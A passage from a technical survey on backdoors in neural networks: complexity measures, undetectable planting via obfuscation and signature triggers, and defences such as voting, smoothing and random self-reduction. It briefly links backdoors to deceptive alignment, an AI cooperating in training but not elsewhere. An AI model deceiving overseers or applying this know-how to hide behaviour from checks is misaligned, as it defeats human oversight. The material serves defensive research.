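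At m = 2²⁰ and above, training stalled unless Tao and Barkeshli started from a model trained on a smaller modulus and mixed in some sequences from that modulus. A stalled training run is therefore poor evidence that a rule is unlearnable. There is better evidence for Kaneko's hard rule because it resembles known hard problems, but the experiment did not include easier inputs or gradually harder tasks.

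### A network built to imitate any learner

The parity calculation depends on averaging over many examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, show that the limit disappears if training uses one example at a time and starts from a specially built network. The gradient for a single example can reveal that example exactly. Abbe and Sandon set the starting weights so that each gradient step stores an example in one part of the network and runs part of a program in another.

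If any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable neural network provably can too, with almost the same accuracy. The network's size and the number of steps are polynomial, and the starting weights do not depend on which function in the class it has to learn. The result still holds with a small amount of noise in each step. For parities, the network can imitate the algebraic method for learning them. But if each step uses the average gradient over all inputs, plus even exponentially small noise, no starting weights let the network learn parities efficiently. For parities on d input bits, with d large, the accuracy stays below ½ + 2^(−d/10) after fewer than 2^(d/10) steps, provided that the learning rate and gradients are not exponentially large.

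*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends the positive result to larger batches. If the computer rounds gradients to multiples of ρ, a specially built network can imitate any learner with batches of fewer than 1/(8ρ) examples. For ρ = 1/1,024, the limit is 127 examples. Training is provably no more powerful than statistical queries only when the batch size is well above 1/ρ², which is about a million for the same ρ.

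These results are compatible with Kaneko's lemma, because a network that imitates efficient learners still cannot learn a rule that no efficient learner can. They also show that training fails on parities because it uses ordinary networks and averaged gradients, not because gradient descent itself cannot learn them. Nobody trains networks from these special starting weights in practice, and a supplier who delivered such a network would already have designed its weights by hand.

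Being able to learn a trigger rule does not always mean being able to make new triggers. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, anyone can use a signed message to narrow the public verification key down to a few candidates. An efficient algorithm can therefore learn the rule "this input contains a valid signature" from labelled examples that include valid signatures. A specially built network could learn it too, because the result of Abbe and colleagues holds for any distribution of examples. Training on the labels alone would then install a backdoor that only the owner of the signing key could activate. A defender could learn the same rule, as the lemma requires, but could not sign a new message. There is no evidence that a network with ordinary random starting weights would learn such a rule.

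### Hidden structure that labels do not supply

Kaneko's lemma covers only the rule that a network learns, not the other information in its weights. Much of that information can come from the seed that a pseudorandom generator expands into the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the rest of the computation is deterministic, anyone with the seed, the code and the data can rebuild the final weights exactly. When a short program also generates the data, as in the experiments on random-number generators, the seed, the training code and that program together can be far shorter than the weight file.

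Training does not make this description easier to find if the generator is secure and the seed is secret. The earlier argument about compressors and untrained weights still applies, because training is efficient and anyone could run it as part of a test against the generator. How much simplicity stays hidden depends on how much of the starting randomness survives training. For example, if training does not use weight decay, the incoming weights of a ReLU unit that is off for every training example can keep their initial values.

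Ordinary training can therefore produce undetectable simplicity without anyone intending it.

It can also be hard to work out how trained weights carry out a simple task. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, is a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers identified five units that track various running maximums, and used the idea to build a slightly larger network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But they could not explain most of the other 11 units, or estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. The largest network they think they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

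The task has a very short description, but that description does not cover the 4.7 per cent of cases the network gets wrong. ARC's difficulty with the problem is also only weak evidence that it is computationally hard, since no reduction connects it to a cryptographic problem and a better method might solve it.

*Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) gives more theoretical evidence that unplanted structure can be hard to find. It studies a one-layer network whose output alternates between two values as its weighted sum increases. In some regimes, different sets of weights that give exactly the same labels exist but appear hard to find. The evidence is an overlap gap, which means that pairs of solutions are either very similar or very different. This gap blocks many algorithms that search by small steps, but it does not prove that no efficient algorithm exists. The network is also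 a mathematical model, not one produced by ordinary training.

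## What weight-based complexity measures can still establish

A short encoding of a network's weights proves that the network is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex. If a compressor shrinks a two-gigabyte weight file to 300 megabytes, the Kolmogorov complexity of the weights is at most 300 megabytes plus the length of the decompressor. The function the network computes has the same bound, plus the length of a short program that runs the network. If the compressor saves nothing, the file may be patternless, or a pseudorandom generator may have expanded it from a 256-bit seed.

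A lower bound requires knowing how the weights or the labels were produced. If the bank watched a physical random source produce the weights, the earlier counting argument shows that any given code has less than one chance in 2⁹⁹ of saving 100 bits. A similar argument works for functions. If a network reproduces 50,000 labels chosen by coin tosses, describing its function to someone who has the inputs almost certainly takes at least 49,980 bits, because fewer than one in a million sets of labels have a shorter description. Without such knowledge, even truly incompressible weights reveal little about the function, since a network with random first-layer weights can still deny every loan.

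### Why compression-based error bounds survive

Some proven bounds on a network's error on new data use the length of an encoding of the network. These bounds require only an upper bound on the network's complexity, so they hold even if its weights contain hidden structure.

Fix a code for classifiers before seeing any training data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. A classifier with true error rate e gets n random examples right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−en) (with the base of natural logarithms in place of the first e). Allow each classifier with an L-bit code a failure probability of ε · 2^(−L). These allowances add up to at most ε. With probability at least 1 − ε, every classifier that fits all n examples therefore has a true error rate of at most

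(L ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / n.

For a 100,000-bit code, a million examples and ε = 0.01, the bound is 6.9 per cent. If the classifier also has a hidden 5,000-bit description in the same code, someone who knew that description could prove a bound of 0.35 per cent. The 6.9 per cent bound is still true, but looser. For a 16-billion-bit file that nobody can compress, the bound is far above 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

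The seed behind an ordinary training run does not help here, because rebuilding the weights from the seed and training code also requires the training data. The code has to be fixed before anyone draws the data, so the data's length counts towards L.

In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) derives a bound of this kind, in which a small weight norm guarantees a short code. This bound is also one-sided, because a large norm does not imply a large error.

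### How many bits a key would save

A planted pattern matters to a complexity estimate only if someone with the key could describe the weights in appreciably fewer bits. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for a value of probability p. The keyholder can use a code designed for the planted distribution, while everyone else has to use one designed for weights without the pattern. The keyholder's average saving is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, minus the number of bits needed to write down the key.

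For a sparse spike, only each row's component t along the secret direction matters. Apart from a shared constant, the honest code spends t²/2 nats on it (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the code designed for the spike spends t²/(2(1 + θ)) + ½ ln(1 + θ). Since t² averages 1 + θ, the keyholder saves an average of

½(θ − ln(1 + θ)) nats per row.

At θ = 1 this is 0.22 bits, so a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units saves 2,213 bits. If the direction involves 100 inputs equally, identifying them takes 803 bits and recording their signs takes another 100. That leaves a net saving of 1,310 bits across a hundred million weights. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the direction be sparse and have length 1, so its entries can also differ in size. Recording their values accurately enough would take about 350 bits instead of 100, reducing the net saving to a little over 1,000 bits.

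With a weaker spike, the key may take more bits to store than it saves. In the example from the discussion of sparse PCA, with 50 secret inputs and θ = 0.3, the key saves 271 bits but takes 500 to store. The two amounts are equal at θ = 0.42. Exhaustive search has much the same limit once constants are included, because honest weights are likely to have some direction that, by chance, fits as well as a spike below this size.

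Gaussian pancakes constrain each row more tightly. Each row's inner product with the key lies within τ of a half-integer, which would happen with probability about 2τ for an honestly sampled row. The keyholder therefore saves at least log₂(1/(2τ)) bits per row. With τ = d^(−b), this is b log₂ d − 1. For d = 100 and b = 3, it is 18.9 bits per row, or 189,000 bits for 10,000 rows. Describing the key takes less than 4,000 bits. The saving shrinks when the weights are stored less precisely, falling to about 6 bits per row in 16-bit floating point, 0.4 bits with 256 evenly spaced values, and zero with 16.

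A near-collision z takes as many bits to write down as it saves in describing the weights. In the layer with 100 rows and 10,000 columns, at the smallest κ for which honest matrices are expected to have a solution, each row satisfies a condition that an honest row meets with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Knowing z therefore saves 100 bits per row, or 10,000 bits in all, but z consists of 10,000 coin tosses and so takes 10,000 bits to write down. A code that averages over every possible z can do slightly better, but the divergence bound of Bogdanov and colleagues limits its average saving to about 0.007 bits. Even for their Fashion-MNIST layer, which compresses much less, the same estimate gives a limit of only about 0.3 bits.

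A supplier who plants a closer collision than honest matrices contain creates a shorter description of the matrix. In the 256 × 784 layer with κ = 0.0015, the net saving is about 1,700 bits. This is equivalent to the earlier result that only about one honest matrix in 10⁵¹² has such a collision, since 10⁵¹² is about 2¹⁷⁰⁰.

The table compares these cases with the seed. The spikes and pancakes are in layers with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden units.

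| Hidden structure | Bits saved with the key | Cost of the key in bits | Net saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike, k = 100, θ = 1 | 2,213 | 903 | 1,310 |
| Spike, k = 50, θ = 0.3 | 271 | 500 | none |
| Pancakes, d = 100, τ = 10⁻⁶ | 189,000 | under 4,000 | about 185,000 |
| Near-collision, 100 × 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | under 0.01 |
| Seed for a billion 16-bit weights | 16 billion | 5,000, including the program | nearly 16 billion |

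Of the three planted directions, the pancakes shorten the weight file the most, but only by 0.003 per cent for a hundred million 64-bit weights. These patterns conceal a behaviour, but anyone estimating the network's complexity can ignore them. A hidden seed or obfuscation can make the estimate wrong by a factor of millions. Obfuscation, for example, can make a network that always denies look like one that contains a million-bit random table.

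### Spectra, norms, sparsity, precision and flatness

Most statistics people use to judge the complexity of weights are also upper bounds, if they bound complexity at all. None would reveal a secure seed, because no efficient test can.

The spectrum of a weight matrix shows how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. If a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix stretches inputs in only 100 independent directions, two million numbers are enough to store it instead of a hundred million, which gives a valid upper bound on its complexity. But a matrix that stretches every direction equally can also be very simple. For example, Hadamard matrices have a mixture of +1s and −1s as entries, yet a few lines of code can print a huge one.

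Spectra also don't show some patterns that a keyholder could use to shorten the file. In Collins and colleagues' more precise backdoor (τ = 1/1,000), someone with the key could save about 9 bits in each of 1,200 rows, or nearly 11,000 bits. They found nothing in the layer's spectrum outside the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for random weights. Two tests of whether the individual weights follow a bell curve gave p-values of 0.98 and 0.28. A planted near-collision has even less effect on the spectrum, which is almost exactly that of an honest layer with one fewer input.

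The norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, does not track description length in these cases either. The spike with θ = 1 raises the sum of squared weights by about 10,000 but shortens the description by 1,310 bits. The near-collision lowers the sum by about 100 and barely shortens the description. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 also changes the norm but not the function.

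Counting the nonzero weights gives another upper bound. If a million of a hundred million weights are nonzero, identifying them takes about eight million bits, and recording their values takes more. The sparse spike would not affect this count, because only its secret direction is sparse and almost all the weights are nonzero. A generator can also determine which weights are zero, so the pattern of zeros may itself have a short description that nobody can find.

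Rounding works in a similar way. If rounding a network's 16-bit weights to 4 bits leaves its answers unchanged, its function has a description a quarter as long. For the billion weights generated from a seed, the new estimate would still be 800,000 times too high. Rounding may also remove a hidden pattern, as it does with the pancakes, so successfully compressing the rounded network doesn't show whether the original had a backdoor.

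Flatness measures how little a network's loss changes when its weights change slightly. It can support an upper bound on the network's complexity, because weights that tolerate large errors need fewer digits. But the network has to tolerate changes to all its weights at once, and many flatness measures are based only on gradients or on changing one weight at a time. The majority-of-three construction of Goldwasser and colleagues gives any threshold network zero gradient, so applying it would make a network that stores a random table look as flat by those measures as one that always denies.

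Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is no better as evidence of complexity. In the ReLU example, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes the next layer's inputs ten times larger. With squared error, the loss then curves 100 times more sharply in the next layer's weights.

### The smallest possible weight norm

A single network's norm can be misleading because of rescaling, but the smallest norm among all networks that compute a given function depends only on the function and the type of network. Musat proves that, for one type of network, this minimum is closely tied to Kolmogorov complexity.

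The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one working position at each step. With enough steps, they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and lies within a fixed range. Add up |w|ᵖ over all the weights, for a fixed p ≥ 1, and divide by δᵖ to get N. With p = 2, this is proportional to the squared norm that weight decay tries to keep small. As the complexity K(f) of a function f grows,

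smallest N ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1.

Musat bounds K(f) from above by turning a network into a program. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. After removing units with no nonzero incoming weights, one can record the position of each remaining weight in about log₂ N bits. The whole network then takes N log₂ N bits plus at most a constant multiple of N.

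The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large square matrix, adds a small circuit that reads the matrix one entry at a time, and has the network run the program. The logarithm arises because the positions carry nearly all the information.

The two sides converge slowly. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the matrix in Musat's proof would have about 375,000. A larger matrix would need fewer at this size, though the theorem does not establish how close to the formula a real network can get.

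No algorithm can compute the smallest N for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order until it found one whose smallest N was above a trillion, then print that string. The program would then be a short description of a string that, according to the theorem, has none, which is a contradiction.

The problem remains hard even when limited to strings that some fast program can print. A looped network could print the two-gigabyte file that a generator expands from a seed by storing the 5,000-bit program and seed in a few thousand nonzero weights and adding a fixed circuit to run the program. Any network that prints a truly random file of the same size needs hundreds of millions of nonzero weights. An efficient training procedure that reliably found a low-norm network for the generated file would therefore distinguish it from a random one and break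 the generator.

Musat says explicitly that the theorem concerns the best possible network, not the one that training reaches. Even the result about the optimum of training with weight decay requires a penalty of the right strength, which depends on the logarithm of the task's shortest achievable code length. Nobody knows this length in advance, but for a million-bit task, a guess that was wrong by a factor of two would change the penalty by only about 5 per cent, so setting the penalty is less difficult than reaching the optimum.

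In practice, the norm of a trained looped network gives another upper bound on complexity, which can still be used to prove that the network generalises. But two networks with different norms may compute the same function, and a network with a larger norm may compute a simpler function than one with a smaller norm.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

A separate line of research asks whether neural networks favour simple functions before they see any data. The idea comes from a theorem of Leonid Levin. If a universal computer runs a program of random bits, the probability that it prints x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, describe a practical version for ordinary computable processes with random inputs:

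P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of complexity from a standard compressor, and a and b are constants that depend on the process.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the bias toward simple functions in networks that compute yes/no functions of seven bits. Each function is a table of 128 answers, and they estimated its complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random a hundred million times and recorded how often each function appeared. The strength of the bias depended on σ_w, the spread of the random weights. At σ_w = 1, the bias roughly offset the far greater number of complex functions. At σ_w = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but most draws produced complex functions because there are so many more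 of them.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors when the target function was simple. For very complex targets, both did badly.

The finding that random networks often compute simple functions rests on upper bounds on complexity, so hidden structure cannot overturn it. A function's frequency alone is enough to prove such a bound. If a function appears with probability 1/1,000, about 10 bits are enough to specify it to someone who knows the architecture and the weight distribution and has unlimited time to compute the probabilities. This holds even if a compressor finds no pattern in the function's table.

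Sampling can also provide a lower bound, which a compressor cannot. A hundred million draws contain about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. If no two draws gave the same function, we could safely infer that most functions the network produces need more than about 40 bits to describe, because there are too few shorter descriptions to cover so many different functions.

The comparison of errors is also safe, because Mingard and colleagues measured the errors directly on inputs the networks had not seen. These measurements support the claim that changing σ_w changes how well a network generalises. Whether simplicity explains this depends partly on the complexity measure, but they report similar results with other measures. Hidden keys are not a realistic objection for tables this small.

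The revised version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The measured distribution over Lempel–Ziv complexity was nearly flat at σ_w = 1, but some functions with high Lempel–Ziv scores have short descriptions that the compressor cannot find. Showing exact cancellation for Kolmogorov complexity would require knowing how much probability those functions carry.

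The evidence from larger networks is less direct. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, Mingard and colleagues again found that increasing σ_w made networks generalise worse. Since they could not list every answer, they estimated complexity with the critical sample ratio, which measures how often a small change to an input changes the network's answer. This measure is not a description length, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity. The parity of all the input bits scores high because flipping any bit changes the answer, yet a line of code can compute it. A function that gives a random answer in each of a million large regions can score low and still take a million bits to describe. The image experiments therefore support a preference for functions that vary slowly, which may or may not have short descriptions.

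*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) points out that the bound places an upper limit on P(x) but no lower one, so a simple output can be very unlikely. In its examples, which include a small network with seven inputs, outputs far below the bound came from unusually simple inputs. A pseudorandom function with a short key fits this description well. It is simple and some network computes it, but random weights will practically never produce it. Such a function can therefore exist even when there is a strong bias toward simple functions.

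Musat's results suggest that the preference for simple functions may not carry over to looped networks. If the weights of a looped transformer are drawn independently from the same distribution, then as the transformer grows, either the probability of a small norm tends to zero or almost every network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the networks with large norms might still favour simple functions.

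### What planted examples imply about ordinary training

The examples of hidden simplicity were all designed by someone. A theorem that some simple networks look complex doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks often, or at all. Dingle and colleagues defend their own estimates in this way. They acknowledge that most compressors would assign high complexity to a simple pattern that had been encrypted, but reply that predictions based on compression have worked well in practice.

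Their main example is the folding of RNA molecules. They predicted how often random sequences of 100 letters would fold into each of 17 shapes, using only each shape's estimated complexity. The predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the true frequencies, rising to 0.97 for sequences of 60 letters. Using the predictions as a starting point also improved a classifier's overall accuracy when it had fewer than about 3,000 training examples. The gains came from a few very common shapes, so accuracy changed little when every shape counted equally.

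This is good evidence that a compressor is useful for RNA shapes, which are not encrypted. It does not show that the same compressor measures complexity correctly elsewhere, and Dingle and colleagues say the predictions are sometimes poor. A successful prediction justifies using an estimate for similar cases, but it does not prove that the estimate is close to the true complexity.

The reply is fairly strong for functions. Training on labelled examples cannot give a network a rule that no efficient learner can learn, and networks with ordinary starting weights fail to learn even some rules that other algorithms learn easily. Such training therefore cannot produce the pseudorandom functions that would most clearly defeat a complexity measure applied to a network's outputs. It can still produce some simple functions that look complex, because a network can memorise a table of outputs from a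 pseudorandom generator, just as it can memorise coin tosses.

The reply is much weaker for weights, because a compressor counts any starting randomness that survives training as complexity, even if it came from a short seed. Suppose two networks of the same size compress to 800 megabytes and 1,200 megabytes. The second may compute a more complex function, or it may have kept more of its random starting weights. Retraining each network from several seeds would show how much the compressed size varies by chance, and comparing the networks' errors on new data would show whether the difference in size predicts anything useful. Neither test would establish which function has the shorter description.

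## Flagging or removing a hidden behaviour without finding its key

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor may still be able to stop people from using one. The undetectability theorems cover the task of examining a model to decide whether someone tampered with it. When an application arrives, the bank can also examine the application, which must contain whatever activates the backdoor in order to trigger it. With the signature backdoor, for example, a bank that has located the verification key in the weights can reject every application that contains a valid signature.

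### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats judging one input as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
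2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D, and must then accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

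It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose the possible functions are those that return 1 on a single 20-bit input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x* could choose the f that returns 1 only at x*, and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random input. These functions disagree on two inputs out of about a million, and f* changes the output at x* from 1 to 0. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with a 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess.

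If the attacker has to commit to f first and inputs are uniformly random, f* must almost always return 1 at x*. The defender can then reject whenever the function returns 1 and be wrong only about once in a million games.

The trigger in this game comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The game is therefore a better model of a backdoor that favours one ordinary-looking applicant than of a backdoor that needs a signature no genuine application would contain.

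### Defence by voting

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "approve if the amount is between a and b" can label two amounts in all four ways. No such rule can approve the smallest and largest of three amounts while denying the middle one, so the VC dimension of this class is 2.

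For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half. With d = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, it is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. The lower figure comes from the following method:

1. Draw 20,000 inputs from D and label them with the suspect function.
2. From these labels alone, predict the function's answer on the input in question. A known prediction method is wrong on at most 0.5 per cent of random inputs at this sample size.
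3. Repeat this 3,000 times with fresh samples, and reject if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

The backdoored function f* differs from the clean function f so rarely that at least 80 per cent of the samples will contain no altered label. Predictions from those samples are the same as for f, so at x* they usually give f(x*) rather than f*(x*). A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate but would more often include an altered label.

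Voting makes the altered samples harmless because the samples are independent. It cannot remove the predictor's errors, because every vote is about the same input. Those errors make the defender fail at most 1 per cent of the time on clean pairs and 2 per cent on backdoored ones, or 1.5 per cent on average. This step also needs a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose x* would choose an input on which the predictor fails.

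The upper limit comes from an attacker who concentrates D on inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the label of the trigger. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender learns nothing about the flip from them.

For a network with a VC dimension of a billion, the guarantee beats guessing only if ε is below about one in 30 billion. A backdoor that fires on a single 256-bit input easily satisfies this condition. However, the prediction method takes exponential time.

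Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that needs only one comparison. The defender picks a random function h from the class, with probability proportional to a prior weight times e^(−m·dist), where dist is the share of inputs on which h and the suspect function disagree. The defender rejects if the two functions disagree on the input in question. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), so the attacker has little influence on the choice. With a suitable prior, this method is as good as voting up to a logarithmic factor. They hope approximations to it will take less compute than retraining many times, but they have not tested any.

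### Defence can be easier than learning

A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random examples, to any desired accuracy. Such an algorithm can replace the slow predictor in the voting method. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning a polynomial-time defender succeeds whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial.

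Defendable functions need not be learnable, at least if programs can consult a shared table of random bits. One example is a large family of random functions, each with one exception written openly in its description. Nobody can learn these functions from examples, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also give a family that can be defended but not learned.

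Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. For uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep that leaf is. If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is below 10⁻¹⁰, the defender rejects when the path to the leaf reads 17 or more different bits.

A random input reaches a particular leaf at that depth with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷. A clean tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so the defender wrongly rejects less than 1 per cent of clean pairs. The trigger follows one path through the clean tree and another through the backdoored tree. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit examined on either path reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Since the trees may disagree on less than one input in 10¹⁰, the two paths must examine at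 least 34 bits between them. The clean path almost always examines 16 or fewer, so the backdoored path examines at least 18 and the defender rejects.

This defence takes no more computation than running the tree once. It inspects how the tree reached its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a mechanistic defence. Thomas Read found a counterexample to the simplest way of extending it to logical formulas, which is to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. His clean formula is "xₙ and xₙ₋₁", and the backdoored one differs only when the first n − 1 bits are all 1 and the last is 0. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula contains a test for n − 1 ones that random inputs almost never pass. But Read rearranged it so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a defender would have to simplify the formula before looking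 for anything unusual.

### Why general circuits cannot be defended

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. Anyone who holds its key K can "puncture" the key at an input x*, producing a new key that computes the function everywhere except x*. The missing value looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

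The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali already allows this. To puncture the key at 010, the owner gives out the seeds at nodes 1, 00 and 011. These seeds generate every leaf except 010, and none of them helps to compute it.

Let the function's output be a single bit. Christiano and colleagues compare three obfuscated circuits, which they would pad to equal size:

1. The clean circuit f computes the function with the full key K.
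2. An intermediate circuit uses the punctured key and has the correct answer for x* written into it.
3. The backdoored circuit f* uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for x* written into it.

The first two circuits compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*. The last two differ only in one stored bit. The correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, and so does its opposite, so no efficient test can determine which one the circuit contains. Because the trigger was chosen at random, the clean circuit with x* is distributed exactly like the clean circuit with a fresh input. The defender therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs in the game.

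A defender with unlimited time would win almost every game. If the inputs have 256 bits and each circuit has a million-bit description, the VC dimension is at most a million and ε is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the voting method fails with probability below 10⁻⁶⁹. A defender who knew K would also win, by computing the correct answer and comparing it with the circuit's output.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system would cooperate during training but not elsewhere. They acknowledge that the analogy is weakest where the game requires a random trigger, because a trained model is under no such restriction. They also distrust defences based on relearning, since a similar learning process would have caused the problem. But people who trained the model themselves have the training data and records, which may help in the way that knowing K does.

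### Averaging over nearby inputs

The bank can also change how it uses the classifier, without deciding whether the model or the input is suspicious. One way to do this is randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues analyse in their 2022 paper. The bank adds random noise to an application several times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If a backdoor depends on the exact last digits of the requested amount, the noise will usually stop it from working.

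The guarantee holds for any classifier, even a maliciously designed one. If every input has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to it, moving the original input by σ/10 changes the average approval rate by at most 4 percentage points, because the two clouds of noisy copies overlap almost completely. If the input moves by 2σ, the limit is 68 points, which is too weak to be useful.

The bank therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is. For the Fourier-feature key of length 20, a 4-point limit requires noise with a standard deviation of 200 in each input, which would obscure pixel values between 0 and 1. Smoothing preserves accuracy only if the correct answers and the distribution of inputs vary slowly enough, but the bank can test that on labelled data. An attacker who knows σ can choose a larger trigger or encode a signature with enough redundancy to survive the noise.

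Smoothing also assumes that most answers near the input are correct. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the inputs in a neighbourhood. Its example is a tax authority whose fraud classifier always clears people on a secret list. If the classifier gives the same false answer for every filing close to theirs, averaging over those filings won't correct it, and the classifier's overall accuracy barely changes.

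### Correcting answers with random queries

*Oblivious Defense* avoids this problem by querying the classifier at points that each look like an ordinary random input, whatever input is being classified. The idea comes from random self-reduction, a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers modulo 100 but be wrong on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute 37 + 58, we pick a random number, such as 80, and use the program to compute 37 + 80 = 17 and 58 − 80 = 78, then 17 + 78 = 95. All three results are correct more than half the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common final result almost always gives the right sum.

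This example works only if the errors are random. An attacker could corrupt every pair that adds up to 95, which is only 1 per cent of all pairs, and the last query would then always fail. A defence against backdoors therefore has to ensure that each query, taken separately, follows the distribution on which the model is known to be accurate, and it has to combine the answers itself.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove hidden behaviour without finding its key when the correct answer is close to a linear function of n inputs and the inputs are distributed uniformly over a bounded convex region. To correct the answer at a point x*, they draw two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. They query the model at both points, extrapolate linearly from the two answers to estimate the answer at x*, and take the median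 estimate over many repetitions. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labelled data, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

This method loses precision. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, almost all the volume is near the surface, so if x* is at the centre, the two points might be at distances 0.998 and 0.999 from it. Errors of size e in opposite directions at these points produce an error of about 2,000e at x*. The error grows in proportion to the dimension n. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined method reduces this growth to about n^0.9 and prevents the attacker from pushing the answer in a chosen direction on average.

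For polynomials of degree d, the same approach uses d + 1 points on a line. The error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is over 700 million for n = 100 input variables and d = 3, ignoring constants. The model would have to be extremely precise on most inputs for the corrected answer to be useful.

They also cover functions of n bits that are combinations of parities, each with a weight of at least τ in absolute value. If the model's mean squared error relative to such a function is at most τ²/4, each parity's weight in the model is within τ/2 of its weight in the function. Every parity in the function therefore has a weight of at least τ/2 in absolute value in the backdoored model, and the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find all of them with a polynomial number of queries. The defender then re-estimates their weights from fresh labelled data and discards the original model.

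This produces a complete clean model, while the methods for linear functions and polynomials correct one answer at a time. It can also be faster than learning. For decision trees of depth log n, the known method of learning from random examples takes time of order n^(log n), but cleaning a model takes polynomial time if its error rate is of order 1/n², or about one in a million for 1,000 input bits.

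In each case, security means that the result is practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but must assume that the correct answers have the required form. Because of that assumption, these results do not contradict the impossibility result for circuits. The assumption also limits their use, since nobody has shown that loan decisions or image labels are close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The paper proves theorems and reports no experiments on trained networks.

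### When correcting is possible but flagging is not

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, prove that flagging bad inputs and correcting the model's answers are equivalent for classification. A defender who can compute the correct answer can flag any input where the model's answer differs from it. Conversely, a defender who can flag bad inputs can return the model's answer on all the others. The proof assumes an honest trainer who faces malicious inputs, and they leave open whether the equivalence holds for backdoored models.

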